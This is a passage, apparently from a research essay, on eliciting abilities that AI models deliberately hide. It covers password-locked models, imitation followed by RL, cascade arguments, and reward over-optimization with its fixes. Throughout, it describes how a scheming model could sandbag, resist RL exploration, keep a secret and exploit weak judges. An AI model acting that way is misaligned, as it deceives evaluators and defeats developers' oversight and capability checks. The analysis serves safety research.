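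The speed is impressive, but the model was hiding only 18 percentage points of accuracy, and a model that scores 80% on a dangerous subject would already worry an evaluator. Half of the demonstrations also came from the context in which the model held back. Imitation should work best in that context, because its guarantee covers inputs like those in the data. A developer who didn't know when a model was holding back might not include demonstrations from that context.

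Jang and colleagues treat both results only as a check that imitation can work, since complete good examples may not exist in the cases people worry about. They call the recovery encouraging but expected, because narrow training had produced the locks and more training could undo them.

### Why RL worked in one study and failed in the other

The two studies can be reconciled because RL needs successes to reinforce. A model that copies a weak model still makes some good attempts, while a model that deliberately avoids success may make none.

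Giving credit for partial success can make it harder for a model to resist RL. Jang and colleagues found that models had more trouble resisting on tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a program must pass ten tests. An all-or-nothing reward gives 0 to a program that passes one test and to a program that passes three. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the program that passes three scores higher, and GRPO makes programs like it more common. To prevent this, the model has to pass the same number of tests on every attempt.

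The strongly locked programming model resisted RL even on a task with partial credit, so partial credit helps but isn't always enough. It would combine well with imitation, though, because demonstrations make better attempts more common, and partial credit lets RL use attempts that are only a little better than the rest.

The comparison also depends on the particular RL runs. Jang and colleagues used one implementation of GRPO and one family of models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They note that a different algorithm or a longer run might have recovered more.

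### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game*, a study by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared imitation with two other ways to draw out a hidden ability: prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. Besides ordinary password-locked models, the researchers built a second kind using circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts the internal activity associated with an ability.

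In a 2024 version of the study, both prompting and steering recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. Neither could recover it on programming, and the models with the new kind of lock were especially resistant. According to Jang and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

So an easy success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to longer work. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, imitation needed the most demonstrations on the exams, while here the exams were the easiest task for prompting. This may be because a prompt has to change only a single choice on an exam, but has to keep the model performing well for hundreds of tokens in a program. But a demonstration of a program gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from.

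*The Elicitation Game* also reports that combining techniques improved the results. This suggests that developers could add better prompts or steering to the two-stage remedy. If a prompt makes a model give even a few strong answers, those answers could serve as demonstrations, or RL could reinforce them directly.

### What locked models leave out

All of these results come from models that researchers trained to hide an ability. A model that withheld an ability for its own reasons could differ in several ways, most obviously in how deeply ingrained the withholding is.

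A password-locked model may have learned little more than a switch that turns the strong answers on. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether their models were easy to unlock because they had added the lock to models that could already do the task. They trained tiny models of 18 million parameters from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked after they had learned the task, but the total was still small. It isn't clear how well results from such a simple task apply to large models.

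Another difference is that most of the locked models had already practised giving strong answers, having been trained on thousands of good solutions to prompts that contained the password. Later training may only have had to bring back something familiar. A scheming model, one that secretly works against its developers, might never have practised doing the hidden task well and would have to work out how.

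One variation partly answers this objection. Greenblatt and colleagues used the form of the question, instead of a password, to control whether the model showed its ability. The model answered well in English with standard mathematical notation and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. It never saw a good solution in the Spanish form during locking, but a few demonstrations still unlocked the ability there. However, it had seen many good solutions to similar problems in English, so this shows only that the practice need not take exactly the same form.

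A scheming model may even be easier to unlock in one respect, because it has to recognize the best answer to avoid it on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore think their results apply better to deliberate sandbagging than to cases where a model fails to show an ability by accident. In a post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt add that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. They expect 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap on a task as narrow as the mathematics problems, even for a scheming model.

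By "ideal" demonstrations, the researchers mean ones close to how the model itself would best do the task, and they say these may be very hard to make. Nobody could write them for work beyond human ability. The Llama 7B experiment is the better guide to that case, and in it imitation alone left much of the hidden ability unrecovered.

Roger and Greenblatt are less confident about RL. A password-locked model has no strategy for resisting training, so if imitation raises its algebra score, it won't try to stop the improvement from spreading to geometry or growing during RL. A scheming model might try to limit both effects. They think there is a reasonable chance that their RL results are considerably more optimistic than results from a scheming model would be.

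They propose "iterative malign initialization", in which a separate team periodically retrains the model during RL to hold back again. Each new version must fit the training data about as well as the one it replaces. In the chess example, the developers would train the model on club players' games, and the team would return a model that also plays like a club player but avoids playing any better. If RL still brought out better play after several such rounds, the developers would have a much better reason to trust RL.

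This would be a harder test than a fixed password because the model's way of holding back could adapt to the training. It would also be pessimistic, because the team knows exactly what the developers are doing, while a real model might not be able to control how training changes it.

### How much an easy success proves

Taylor and colleagues, who revealed the hidden performance of their locked models with a single demonstration, also warn that elicitation may be harder when models sandbag because of goals they developed in training or reasoning about their situation. All their locked models were also versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

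*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a model reveals its hidden ability at the first attempt to elicit it, this may show only that the ability was poorly hidden, in which case the result provides little evidence about future, more capable models. The paper aims to build models that keep hiding an ability under both prompting and training.

A stronger lock can damage the ability it is meant to hide. If it does, later training will fail to recover the ability even though the model isn't hiding anything. Researchers can check that the full ability is still present by testing the model with a password or in a normal context, where the model isn't trained to hide it.

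These criticisms weaken the successes more than the failures. Success on an easily unlocked model is only weak evidence that a method will work when the withholding is deeper, but if a method fails even on the easy model, there is less reason to expect it to work on a harder one. Developers should therefore take two failures seriously. Imitating Llama 7B did not bring out everything that even simple password-locked models could do, and RL alone failed when the model started out performing very poorly.

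The successes still matter for tasks whose results people can check. Roger and Greenblatt discuss the hypothesis that models cannot sandbag on such tasks, because developers can train on the score until the ability appears. They see their study as evidence that this is roughly right for many tasks in practice but probably wrong in general, since RL failed when the starting policy was extremely weak. A modest set of demonstrations can fix a weak starting policy, but it may not be enough if the model imitates the demonstrations faithfully and still avoids doing any better than they do.

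## Whether giving up part of a withheld ability gives up the rest

Suppose a model could beat grandmasters at chess but plays like a club player after training on club players' games. The third premise is that it won't hold back the rest of its strength once RL begins. Whether this is true depends on what the imitation stage changed. It might have weakened the model's general tendency to hold back, or only taught the model what level to play at.

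### The cascade argument

In the Redwood Research notes that proposed the two-stage remedy, Greenblatt asks what happens when training makes a model do one good thing that it was deliberately avoiding. One of the examples is a model that criticizes other work. Suppose it reviews computer programs and leaves out the subtlest mistakes. The argument then has four steps:

1. The developers obtain a good review of a kind the model was avoiding. They can do this by planting a subtle mistake in a program themselves, since they can then point it out even if they could never have found it.
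2. They train the model on this review. The model becomes more likely to mention that mistake, and its tendency to leave out other subtle mistakes may also weaken.
3. During RL, the model therefore sometimes mentions other mistakes that it used to leave out.
4. The reward makes those reviews more common, which weakens the tendency further and brings out still more of them.

Whether this cascade keeps growing depends on how strongly each good output encourages others. Suppose every rewarded output leads, on average, to 0.5 further outputs that the model would otherwise have avoided. One demonstration then leads to only one further output in total, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1. If the figure is 1.1, each round is 10% larger than the last, and the fiftieth is more than 100 times the size of the first. Greenblatt gives no estimate of this figure and lists whether such cascades happen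 at all as an open question.

Greenblatt suspects that it would be hard for a model to stop a cascade partway, because it would have to try some of the outputs it used to avoid while still never trying others. Stopping partway would be even harder for several different models that all train on the best attempt any of them makes. They would have to avoid exactly the same outputs and settle on a new shared limit whenever training moved the old one. Greenblatt thinks that combining a few well-aimed demonstrations with such a group of models might even bring out behavior that no person could demonstrate.

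The model also has to judge correctly what the demonstrations contain. If it withholds something because it believes no person could do it, and a demonstration then shows someone doing it, training acts directly on the withholding. A 5% risk of such a mistake might not matter much for one withheld item, but with 100 items and an independent 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one mistake is 99.4%. The risks may not be independent, though, since a model with an accurate general picture of what people can do would be right about nearly all 100 items. A mistake also starts a cascade only if the second step of the argument holds.

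### Global and local withholding

Stastny and Shlegeris simplify the disagreement by treating a model's behavior as the result of two decisions, a global one about whether to hold back in general and a local one about whether to hold back on a given type of input. If training on the demonstrations changes the global decision, a cascade can begin. If it changes only the local one, the model performs at the demonstration level on inputs like those in the data, as the imitation guarantee implies, and still holds back everywhere else.

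There are reasons to expect either result. A purely local change would be hard for a language model to make, because it has no obvious way to memorize the set of demonstrations. In a single pass through the network, it would have to predict what the demonstrator would do, match that, and avoid doing well in other situations. But Stastny and Shlegeris point out that a model can easily recognize some demonstrations, either because it can tell its own work from other people's or because the work is far below what it can do, and this could make a local change easier.

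The further the demonstrations fall below the model's full ability, the more RL could recover, but the easier it is for the model to treat them as a special case. A model that gives up part of a withheld ability may therefore be most likely to give up the rest when the demonstrations are already close to its full ability and there is little left to gain.

Stastny and Shlegeris hope for a "virtuous cycle" that starts with a trusted model's best attempts. If these are sometimes better than what the suspect model has been producing, training it to imitate them counteracts its holding back. The suspect model may then try better outputs, which RL can reinforce. They think this could be very effective, unless the model just learns to reproduce the demonstrations.

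In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues argued that if a single goal and strategy lie behind all of a model's holding back, training against it on any task is more likely to remove it on every task, because the updates can act on the mechanism that all the cases share. A model that holds back on several tasks for different reasons could stop on one and continue on the others.

The imitation loss alone gives no reason to expect the model to outperform the demonstrations. When training raises the probability of a club player's move, it lowers the total probability of the other moves, which may include the one a grandmaster would play. A model that fits club games perfectly has also learned to make club players' mistakes.

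### A chess player shown club games

Chess is a favorable case for the cascade because strong and weak play have much in common. Club players often choose the move a grandmaster would, and many of their mistakes come from calculating one move too few or misjudging a familiar kind of position.

Stastny and Shlegeris note that when a good action resembles a worse one, making the worse one more likely can also raise the probability of the good one. The mathematics of a small RL update shows how. Suppose the model plays move B, and RL updates the weights with step size η and advantage a. For another move A that the model did not play,

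$$\Delta \log \pi(A) \approx \eta\, a\; \nabla \log \pi(A) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(B)$$

Each gradient ∇ shows how a small change in each weight would affect the log-probability of a move. If the two moves depend on many of the same weights in the same way, the product is positive, and rewarding B also makes A more likely. In chess, B might be a decent defensive move and A a slightly better one that follows from the same idea. Once A is likely enough for the model to play it, RL can reward it directly, which makes an even better move more likely. Chess skill has many such intermediate steps.

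Holding back in chess also requires many separate judgments. In a single training step of 512 games, with 40 moves each, the model makes about 20,000 moves. If one in 200 is stronger than a club player's would have been, the step includes about 100 stronger moves. Each improves the chance of winning only a little, and a win rewards every other move in the game too, so the signal is noisy. But the stronger moves may share a cause, such as looking further ahead, which RL can strengthen.

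Even a model that imitated club players perfectly would probably not stay at club level, because RL would reinforce its better games and make its mistakes less common. The game-playing programs that started from human games improved this way with no hidden ability to draw on. So the model might surpass its demonstrations through ordinary learning during RL, even if the demonstrations did nothing to weaken its tendency to withhold ability.

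Ordinary learning can be slow, however, and may not reach the full level of the withheld ability. Some chess ideas also have no slightly weaker version. A long-term sacrifice can look like a blunder for ten moves, and a player who carries out only half of the plan loses a piece. A model could improve steadily while still avoiding a few ideas like this.

### A model that knows one secret

Suppose a model learned the ten-digit code to a safe from its training data. Its developers train it on demonstrations of locksmiths drilling through the lock, then reward it for opening the safe. None of the demonstrations contains the code.

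Withholding is easy here, as with the Linux flaw that Stastny and Shlegeris describe, because the model can identify the rewarded action and that action is very different from the alternatives. If the model typed digits at random, it would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of guessing the ten-digit code on each attempt. Over 5.3 million attempts, the number R1-Zero made in all of its training, the chance would be about 0.05%. A code with nine correct digits fails like any other wrong code, so RL has no partial success to reinforce.

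RL could make the model excellent at drilling without making it any more likely to enter the code. Drilling and entering the code share few of the weights that matter, so the product of their gradients in the formula is close to zero. The argument from many judgments doesn't help much either, because the model has only one thing to withhold. If it has a 5% chance of misjudging the demonstrations, it has a 95% chance of keeping the code secret through them.

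RL gains nothing from a secret until the model first mentions it, but a single mention may be enough to draw it out. If one attempt in a group uses the code and the rest fail, that attempt gets a large advantage, and RL soon makes the code common. A skill, by contrast, tends to come out gradually.

A model that keeps a secret well would probably first mention it only if training made it stop holding back altogether. If imitating the locksmiths had that effect, the model might simply enter the code. Stastny and Shlegeris are pessimistic about cases like this, such as getting a model to reveal a secret signal that it uses to collude with another model.

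### Hidden facts that came back together

Some evidence suggests that separate facts can be recovered together. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) examines whether methods meant to delete knowledge from a model remove it or only hide it. One test used the years in which major events of the 20th century took place.

In one study, researchers applied an unlearning method to Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 of the facts the method was meant to remove and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of different events. For facts from the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Because the facts had little content in common, retraining probably undid whatever had hidden them all.

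The 88% looks somewhat better than it is, because the test used multiple-choice questions. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 57%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so retraining would have restored about 80% of the accuracy above guessing.

The bigger difference from the safe is that a single process had hidden all the facts, including the ones used for retraining. A closer parallel would be a model withholding 785 codes, 628 of which its developers already knew. The model also wasn't withholding anything on purpose. Still, the experiment shows that recovery can spread between facts that have nothing in common except the process that hid them.

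### Spread from one topic to another

Similarly, training a locked model on demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that the lock spread to subjects they had left out when they trained the model to hold back, so the lock seems to have been fairly general.

Taylor and colleagues found that not every correct demonstration works. Their models needed only one correct demonstration of a task on which they were holding back, but they kept withholding the ability after demonstrations of tasks on which they were not. This doesn't count against the cascade argument, because those demonstrations contained nothing that the models had been avoiding, so the models never gave up the first part of what they were withholding.

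The clearest evidence for local withholding comes from separate experiments by Brown and colleagues. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to give wrong answers on every subject, then used RL to reward correct answers in debates between two copies of the model. In some runs, the model was prompted to keep underperforming on health questions and to answer everything else normally.

Training only on other subjects carried over to health almost perfectly without that instruction, but barely improved the health answers with it. The model often revealed in the debates that it was holding back, and the judge penalized it. When half of the training questions were about health, accuracy on health and on the other subjects rose at the same rate.

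Brown and colleagues call this "generalisation splitting". They suggest that the model begins a health question by reasoning about underperforming, which puts it in a different situation from the ones where it learned to answer correctly. Improvement still carried over when the model had to do something unrelated, writing a haiku, before answering health questions.

These results show that a tendency to hold back can stop improvement from spreading, even when the model is bad at holding back. But the model's reason for holding back was an instruction in the prompt for every health question, so training could not remove it. If the reason were in the weights, demonstrations might weaken it. The experiment also used RL without demonstrations, on short multiple-choice questions. It may most closely resemble a scheming model that works out anew, each time it answers, that it should hold back.

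The experiments on facts and subjects all test whether recovery spreads from one question to another. In the chess example, the model has to play better in the same positions where it now plays a club player's move, so recovery has to spread from mediocre answers to excellent ones.

### Little sign of overshoot

If giving up part of a withheld ability weakens the avoidance in general, locked models that imitate middling demonstrations should briefly perform better than those demonstrations. This is the closest test of the idea, and the effect was small and inconsistent. Greenblatt also considers the speed of RL on locked models some evidence against the rest of the ability quickly following, since RL recovered the hidden ability reasonably efficiently but not extremely so.

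A later result supports this. Brown and colleagues trained a small Llama model to accept false claims about health, then used RL with a perfectly accurate judge to reward it for rejecting them. After 6,380 steps, the share of false claims it caught had risen from 8% to about 74% and was still rising. A copy that had not been trained to accept false claims had leveled off near 90% long before. RL was slow to undo the earlier training, even on the topic that training had covered.

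The missing overshoot is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt and colleagues scored only answers sampled at a temperature of 0. Suppose imitation raised the probability of the model's best answer from one in a billion to 1%. The score would not change, because some other answer would still be the most likely. But 15% of groups of 16 attempts would now contain the best answer, so RL could reinforce it. Imitation could therefore have an effect far too small to show up as overshoot but large enough for RL to succeed where it would otherwise fail.

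Greenblatt raises the same possibility in the notes. The follow-up, in which RL came after a little training on middling answers, seemed to go better than RL alone, although Greenblatt calls the results inconclusive. The models also probably didn't understand that they were holding back, so they had no general intention of holding back for training to weaken.

On this evidence, a rapid cascade looks unlikely, at least in models like these, but a slow one is still possible. That might be enough for a gradual skill, because RL can also improve it through ordinary learning. The third premise is much less secure for an isolated secret, which RL could leave untouched while improving everything around it.

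### Observations that would favor each side

Password-locked models would allow a more sensitive test than checking for overshoot. Researchers can use the password to obtain a model's strong answers, then calculate how likely the model is to give the same answers without it. By repeating the calculation after every few demonstrations, they could detect a rise in that probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which no practical amount of sampling would reveal.

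| Measurement after imitating middling demonstrations | If avoidance weakens in general | If the model only matches the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of its strong answers to the same questions | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Score in other locked subjects | Rises | Barely changes |
| Progress during RL | Faster than an honest model that starts at the same level | No faster, and may stop near the demonstration level |
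| A planted secret that no demonstration contains | Appears in some attempts | Never appears |

RL can improve any model that starts with middling answers, so a locked model needs to be compared with an honest one. If a locked chess model and an honest one improved from club level at the same speed, the improvement would not be evidence that the locked model had started to use its hidden strength. It would be good evidence of local withholding if the locked model stayed at club level while the honest one kept improving.

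Greenblatt proposes taking models that understand their situation and reliably avoid one type of action, and training them on a few examples of that action. Such models would provide better evidence about deliberate withholding than models that learned to respond to a password. A planted secret, such as a random ten-digit code, would be especially informative because the model could not have learned it from the reward or from demonstrations of drilling. If the model revealed the code after that training, the most natural explanation would be that it had become less inclined to hold back in general. If it never did, it might still reveal a skill, which, unlike a code, can also emerge through small improvements.

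## Recognising work that is better than the demonstrations

A model that stops holding back will sometimes give better answers than the ones it imitated. RL makes those answers common only if the reward scores them higher, and the argument's fourth premise is that it does. The demonstrations can't help with the scoring, because they contain no examples of the better work.

### Tasks that people can check

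Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from AI, has proposed a hypothesis called "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training techniques can get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it, its developers can check whether the model has done it, and the model isn't wildly superhuman.

The developers don't need to know how to do the task themselves. Carlsmith imagines a computer the developers can't hack, which shows a blue banana only if someone has broken in, so they can reward the model whenever the banana appears. The main reason to expect this to work is that the model already knows how to break in, and rewarding each success makes it more likely to do so again. The main objection is exploration hacking, and Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

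A weaker version covers only tasks the developers can do themselves, and is easier to defend because they can show the model what to do. A warm start connects the two versions. The developers demonstrate what they can do, then use the check to reward the model for going further. This helps most when success comes in degrees. For example, developers who can break into older computers can demonstrate that, then reward the model for breaking into slightly newer ones. A warm start helps much less if the only way in is a single flaw that the model is concealing.

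Carlsmith adds that a model might choose not to hold back because it can't be sure which tasks its developers could demonstrate. But this uncertainty gives the model little reason to reveal abilities that are obviously beyond any person.

The exceptions matter more for some purposes than for others. Developers who want a model to find security flaws can check the flaws it reports. But if they are testing whether a model is dangerous and it fails at the task, they also need to know that the task isn't one of the exceptions.

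The hypothesis does not apply to some tasks. For example, if nobody can tell which ideas for AI alignment would work, developers can reward only the ideas that look good to them.

### From a won game to a research plan

Tasks differ in how well a judge can rank work that is better than its own.

| Work | Is checking easier than doing? | What a faulty reward reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| A won game | Yes, because the rules decide the winner | Tricks that exploit errors in the simulator |
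| A machine-checked proof | Yes, once the statement is right | Proofs of a statement that nobody intended |
| Code with tests | Partly, because tests cover only some cases | Code that passes the tests and fails in use |
| A critique | Usually, once someone has made it | Invented or trivial faults |
| A research plan | Often not, without carrying it out | Plans that read well |

A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, so it can accept one that no mathematician would have found. But it doesn't check whether the statement is worth proving. If someone writes a theorem about even primes greater than 2, any conclusion follows because there are no such numbers, and the checker will accept a valid but worthless proof.

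Running tests on code is easy, but making sure they capture what people want is not. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026) on Daniel Vaughan's blog, researchers on the Qwen team argue that checking whether code matches its user's intent has become harder than producing the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, also warn that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

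A critique can be much easier to confirm than to think of. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but checks only whether the file's path starts with that text. Once a critic points out that other folders could have similar names, anyone can see that a file in "/safedir-old" would pass the check, even if they would not have noticed the problem themselves. But McAleese and colleagues note that people may struggle to confirm obscure claims.

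Research plans are the hardest to judge. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed language-processing researchers 45 pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair had worked better. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The sample is small, but the ideas came from human researchers, so plans are hard to judge well before they become superhuman.

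Ratings can also favor the wrong plans. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from either a person or a language model, spending about 100 hours on each. Before the researchers started, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI's ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The final difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's scores had fallen significantly more. Rewarding a model based on the early ratings would have reinforced an advantage that disappeared when people tried the ideas.

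### A judge that can see only so far

A reward can be inaccurate and still work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. GRPO cancels such an error completely when it subtracts the group's mean. The harmful errors are those that change which answers score higher.

Suppose that after imitation, 25% of a model's answers are worth 40 points, 55% are worth 60, 15% are worth 80 and 5% are worth 100. The average is 60, the same as the demonstration level. Each round of RL doubles an answer's relative frequency for every point of reward. The table compares three judges:

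- **Perfect:** gives the four kinds of answer rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.
- **Limited:** recognizes that 40 is worse than 60, but ranks everything from 60 upwards at random, so all those answers earn 1 on average.
- **Limited and fooled:** also gives a reward of 2 to an impressive answer that is worth nothing. The model starts by giving this answer once in 1,000 attempts, in place of an answer worth 40.

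| Rounds of RL | Average quality, perfect judge | Limited judge | Limited and fooled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 69.8 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 3 | 90.4 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| 5 | 97.9 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 66.7 | 28.2 |

With the limited judge, average quality stops rising at 66.7, the average of the answers that were already worth 60 or more. RL has removed the bad answers, but it never favors an answer worth 100 over one worth 60. The same would happen with a model that had stopped holding back, so a score that levels off may reflect the limits of the judge.

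The fooled judge does more harm. The average reward it gives rises from 0.75 to 1.58 over the ten rounds, while true quality first improves and then falls to less than half its starting level.

Real judges can have more trouble with better answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers, and treated a stronger model's preferences as correct. The rubrics picked the better answer in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a more capable one. Ties counted as errors, and many good answers may have received the same score, so 40.3% doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing.

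Zhang and colleagues also used a simplified model to calculate how much such errors matter. A judge that reverses the order of the best answers can look adequate at first, but the quality of the model's answers collapses as training continues. A judge that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly still leads to nearly the best possible result after moderate training. Ranking the best answers correctly matters most because RL keeps moving the model towards them.

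### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Over-optimization happens when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones.

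All these language models had first imitated human demonstrations, so the experiment tested a warm start followed by optimization. The true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They found that these formulas fit the gain in true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

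The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more preference data both helped. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this might depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far more preference data can raise the peak. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow, the attainable gain grows roughly as

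$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require about a trillion comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, it fit the best true scores well, although a formula using log M fit almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize, but the proof shows why comparisons between ordinary answers might give little information about excellent ones. It also assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so collecting new ones as the model improves might work better.

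Current language models make better judges, but over-optimization still occurs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with another model grading its answers against rubrics. Three leading models then checked the grades. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward kept rising while the scores from the three checkers leveled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

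A stronger grader kept that share at 15–21%, with no upward trend. But judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, and better grading can't correct for something that the criteria leave out.

The decline can begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment on legal reasoning in which, between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The answers also became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

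### Rewards for resembling the demonstrations

When developers have no independent measure of quality, they might reward a model for giving answers like those in the demonstrations. This turns the demonstration level into a ceiling. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that the demonstrators would have given an answer, and the model starts as a perfect copy of them. The formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β then becomes

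$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_{\text{demo}}(o)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature: common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, whatever their quality. If each score in the earlier example stands for a single answer and β is 1, the answer scoring 60 rises from 55% to 78%, while the one scoring 100 falls from 5% to 0.6%. The average score drops slightly, from 60 to 58. In other cases the average could rise, as it did for the chess models, whose moves were effectively chosen by a vote among their players. But RL would still make an answer rarer if it was unusual because it was better.

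A judge that has learned to tell the model's work from the demonstrators' would have a similar effect, since it would penalize work for being better than the demonstrations as well as for being worse.

Rubrics can also bring back this ceiling, though less obviously. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write research plans, using goals and grading criteria that other models extract from experts' documents. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, point out that if the question and the criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. They instead take the question from the paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. With this split, the question revealed 3.7% of the criteria, compared with 12–34% in existing datasets.

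Grading against criteria doesn't remove the ceiling, however. If the criteria describe one team's method, a plan that reaches the goal by a better method could lose points for leaving out that team's steps. Criteria about the result, such as whether an experiment could distinguish between two explanations, would leave more room for a better plan.

### Helping the judge

Carlsmith's hypothesis allows people to use AI when they check a task, so training AI on some tasks can help people check others that they couldn't check before. McAleese and colleagues tested a version of this at OpenAI. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them, then used RL to train a model called CriticGPT to write critiques. When people compared critiques, they had a known bug to look for.

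CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Critics can therefore correct human ratings that would otherwise lead training to reward faulty answers.

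CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and found a similar number of real bugs. Finding faults solves only part of the problem, because a judge comparing two research plans with no obvious faults still has to recognise which is more valuable.

The critic might also be the model that is holding back. Even after training on planted faults, as Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests, it could leave out any fault it was confident nobody else could find, including one that people would easily understand once they saw it.

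Debate gives the judge arguments from both sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers, another criticizes the answer, and the first can reply. With a weakened judge, adding the reply raised accuracy nearly to the level that a normal judge reached without the reply. So a weaker judge can use the abilities of the models it is judging.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews earlier work with less encouraging results. Short debates didn't improve accuracy in early experiments where judges had limited access to the text. Debate worked better when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. Training debaters with RL improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A persuasive argument for an excellent answer may look much like one for a bad answer,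 especially if neither side can point to anything the judge can verify.

### Rewarding what happens

Developers can avoid some of these problems by carrying out the work and rewarding the result. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores, so no judge had to recognise the better idea in advance. In one task, the model had to improve an algorithm for training a small model in mathematics. The original algorithm gave 48.0% accuracy. A search that kept building on ideas that had worked found a different method that reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best solution from students in a Stanford graduate course.

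RL was less successful in the same system. It raised the average score of the model's ideas but not the best score, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. For scientific discovery, the best score matters more than the average. An accurate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that RL will produce exceptional work.

Measuring results doesn't rule out cheating either. In another task, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. Several times during development, its changes let the language model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the final test to prevent this.

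Each idea also required a real experiment, which is practical for training small models but not when a result takes years or a failed attempt could be dangerous. As a cheaper substitute for experiments, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to choose the better of two ideas, using 6,000 pairs with known results instead of people's opinions, and let it look up earlier papers. On the pairs the experts had judged, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with their 48.9%. On a larger test set, it was correct 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance.

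A judge like this could help a model surpass the plans it imitated, even if no person could tell that the new plans were better. But it would still be a learned reward, and RL could find plans that it overrates. Developers could run some of those plans and retrain the judge on the results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an analysis of a similar approach, in which developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on new human feedback. This slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.
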